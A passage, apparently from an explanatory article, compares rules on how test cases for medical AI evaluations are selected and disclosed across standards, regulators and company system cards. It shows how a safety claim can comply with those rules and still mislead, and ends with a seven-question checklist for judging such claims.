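Developers of general-purpose models decide for themselves what to disclose. OpenAI states in its system cards that its challenging prompts don't represent ordinary traffic, and it also reports forecasts from more representative conversations. Both practices are voluntary, so the company could drop either one.

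### What neither kind of rule catches

| | Disclosure of how cases were chosen | Representative cases |
|---|---|---|
| QUADAS-2 and QUADAS-3 | Missing information lowers the grade | Poor selection lowers the grade |
| STARD-AI | Required of authors who follow it | Not required |
| FDA guidance on imaging software | Recommended | Recommended, with enrichment allowed |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required, to the authorities | Required |
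| System cards | Up to the company | Up to the company |

If developers had to disclose how they selected test cases, anyone who read the methods section could see that a test set consisted of textbook cases. A rule requiring representative cases would go further and forbid the developer to rely on that set alone. Some misleading claims would still comply with both rules.

Suppose a company tests a medical chatbot on 300 conversations drawn at random from real use, describes the sampling in full, and advertises that the chatbot gave no dangerous advice. Although the advertisement is true, by the rule of three the failure rate could be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures if people have a million such conversations a day.

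A company can also satisfy a representativeness rule by defining its target population narrowly. If it wrote a chatbot's intended purpose to cover only patients like the volunteers in the AMIE trial, a random sample of such patients would be representative. If the company then put the chatbot on a public website, the test would not show how well it worked for many of the people who used it.

A representative sample can also go out of date when the model, its users or medical guidelines change. For example, the mix of hospital patients changed when COVID-19 arrived.

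### Questions to ask about a safety claim

1. **Target population:** Which people, uses and settings is the claim about, and do they match how people will really use the system?
2. **Source of cases:** Did the cases come from real use, hospital files, published reports or someone's imagination, and who could never have entered that source?
3. **Exclusions:** How many cases dropped out at each step, including unreadable inputs and cases on which experts disagreed, and what would the result be if the system had failed on all of them?
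4. **Filters that used model results:** Did anyone keep or drop cases because of how a model performed on them, and was it one of the models under comparison?
5. **Number of distinct cases:** How many separate patients, scenarios or requests lie behind the responses, both overall and in the group that the claim is about?
6. **Weights:** Does the overall rate use the shares of each stratum in real use, and where did those shares come from?
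7. **Dates:** When did the cases arise, when did the model's training data end, when did the test take place, and what has changed since?
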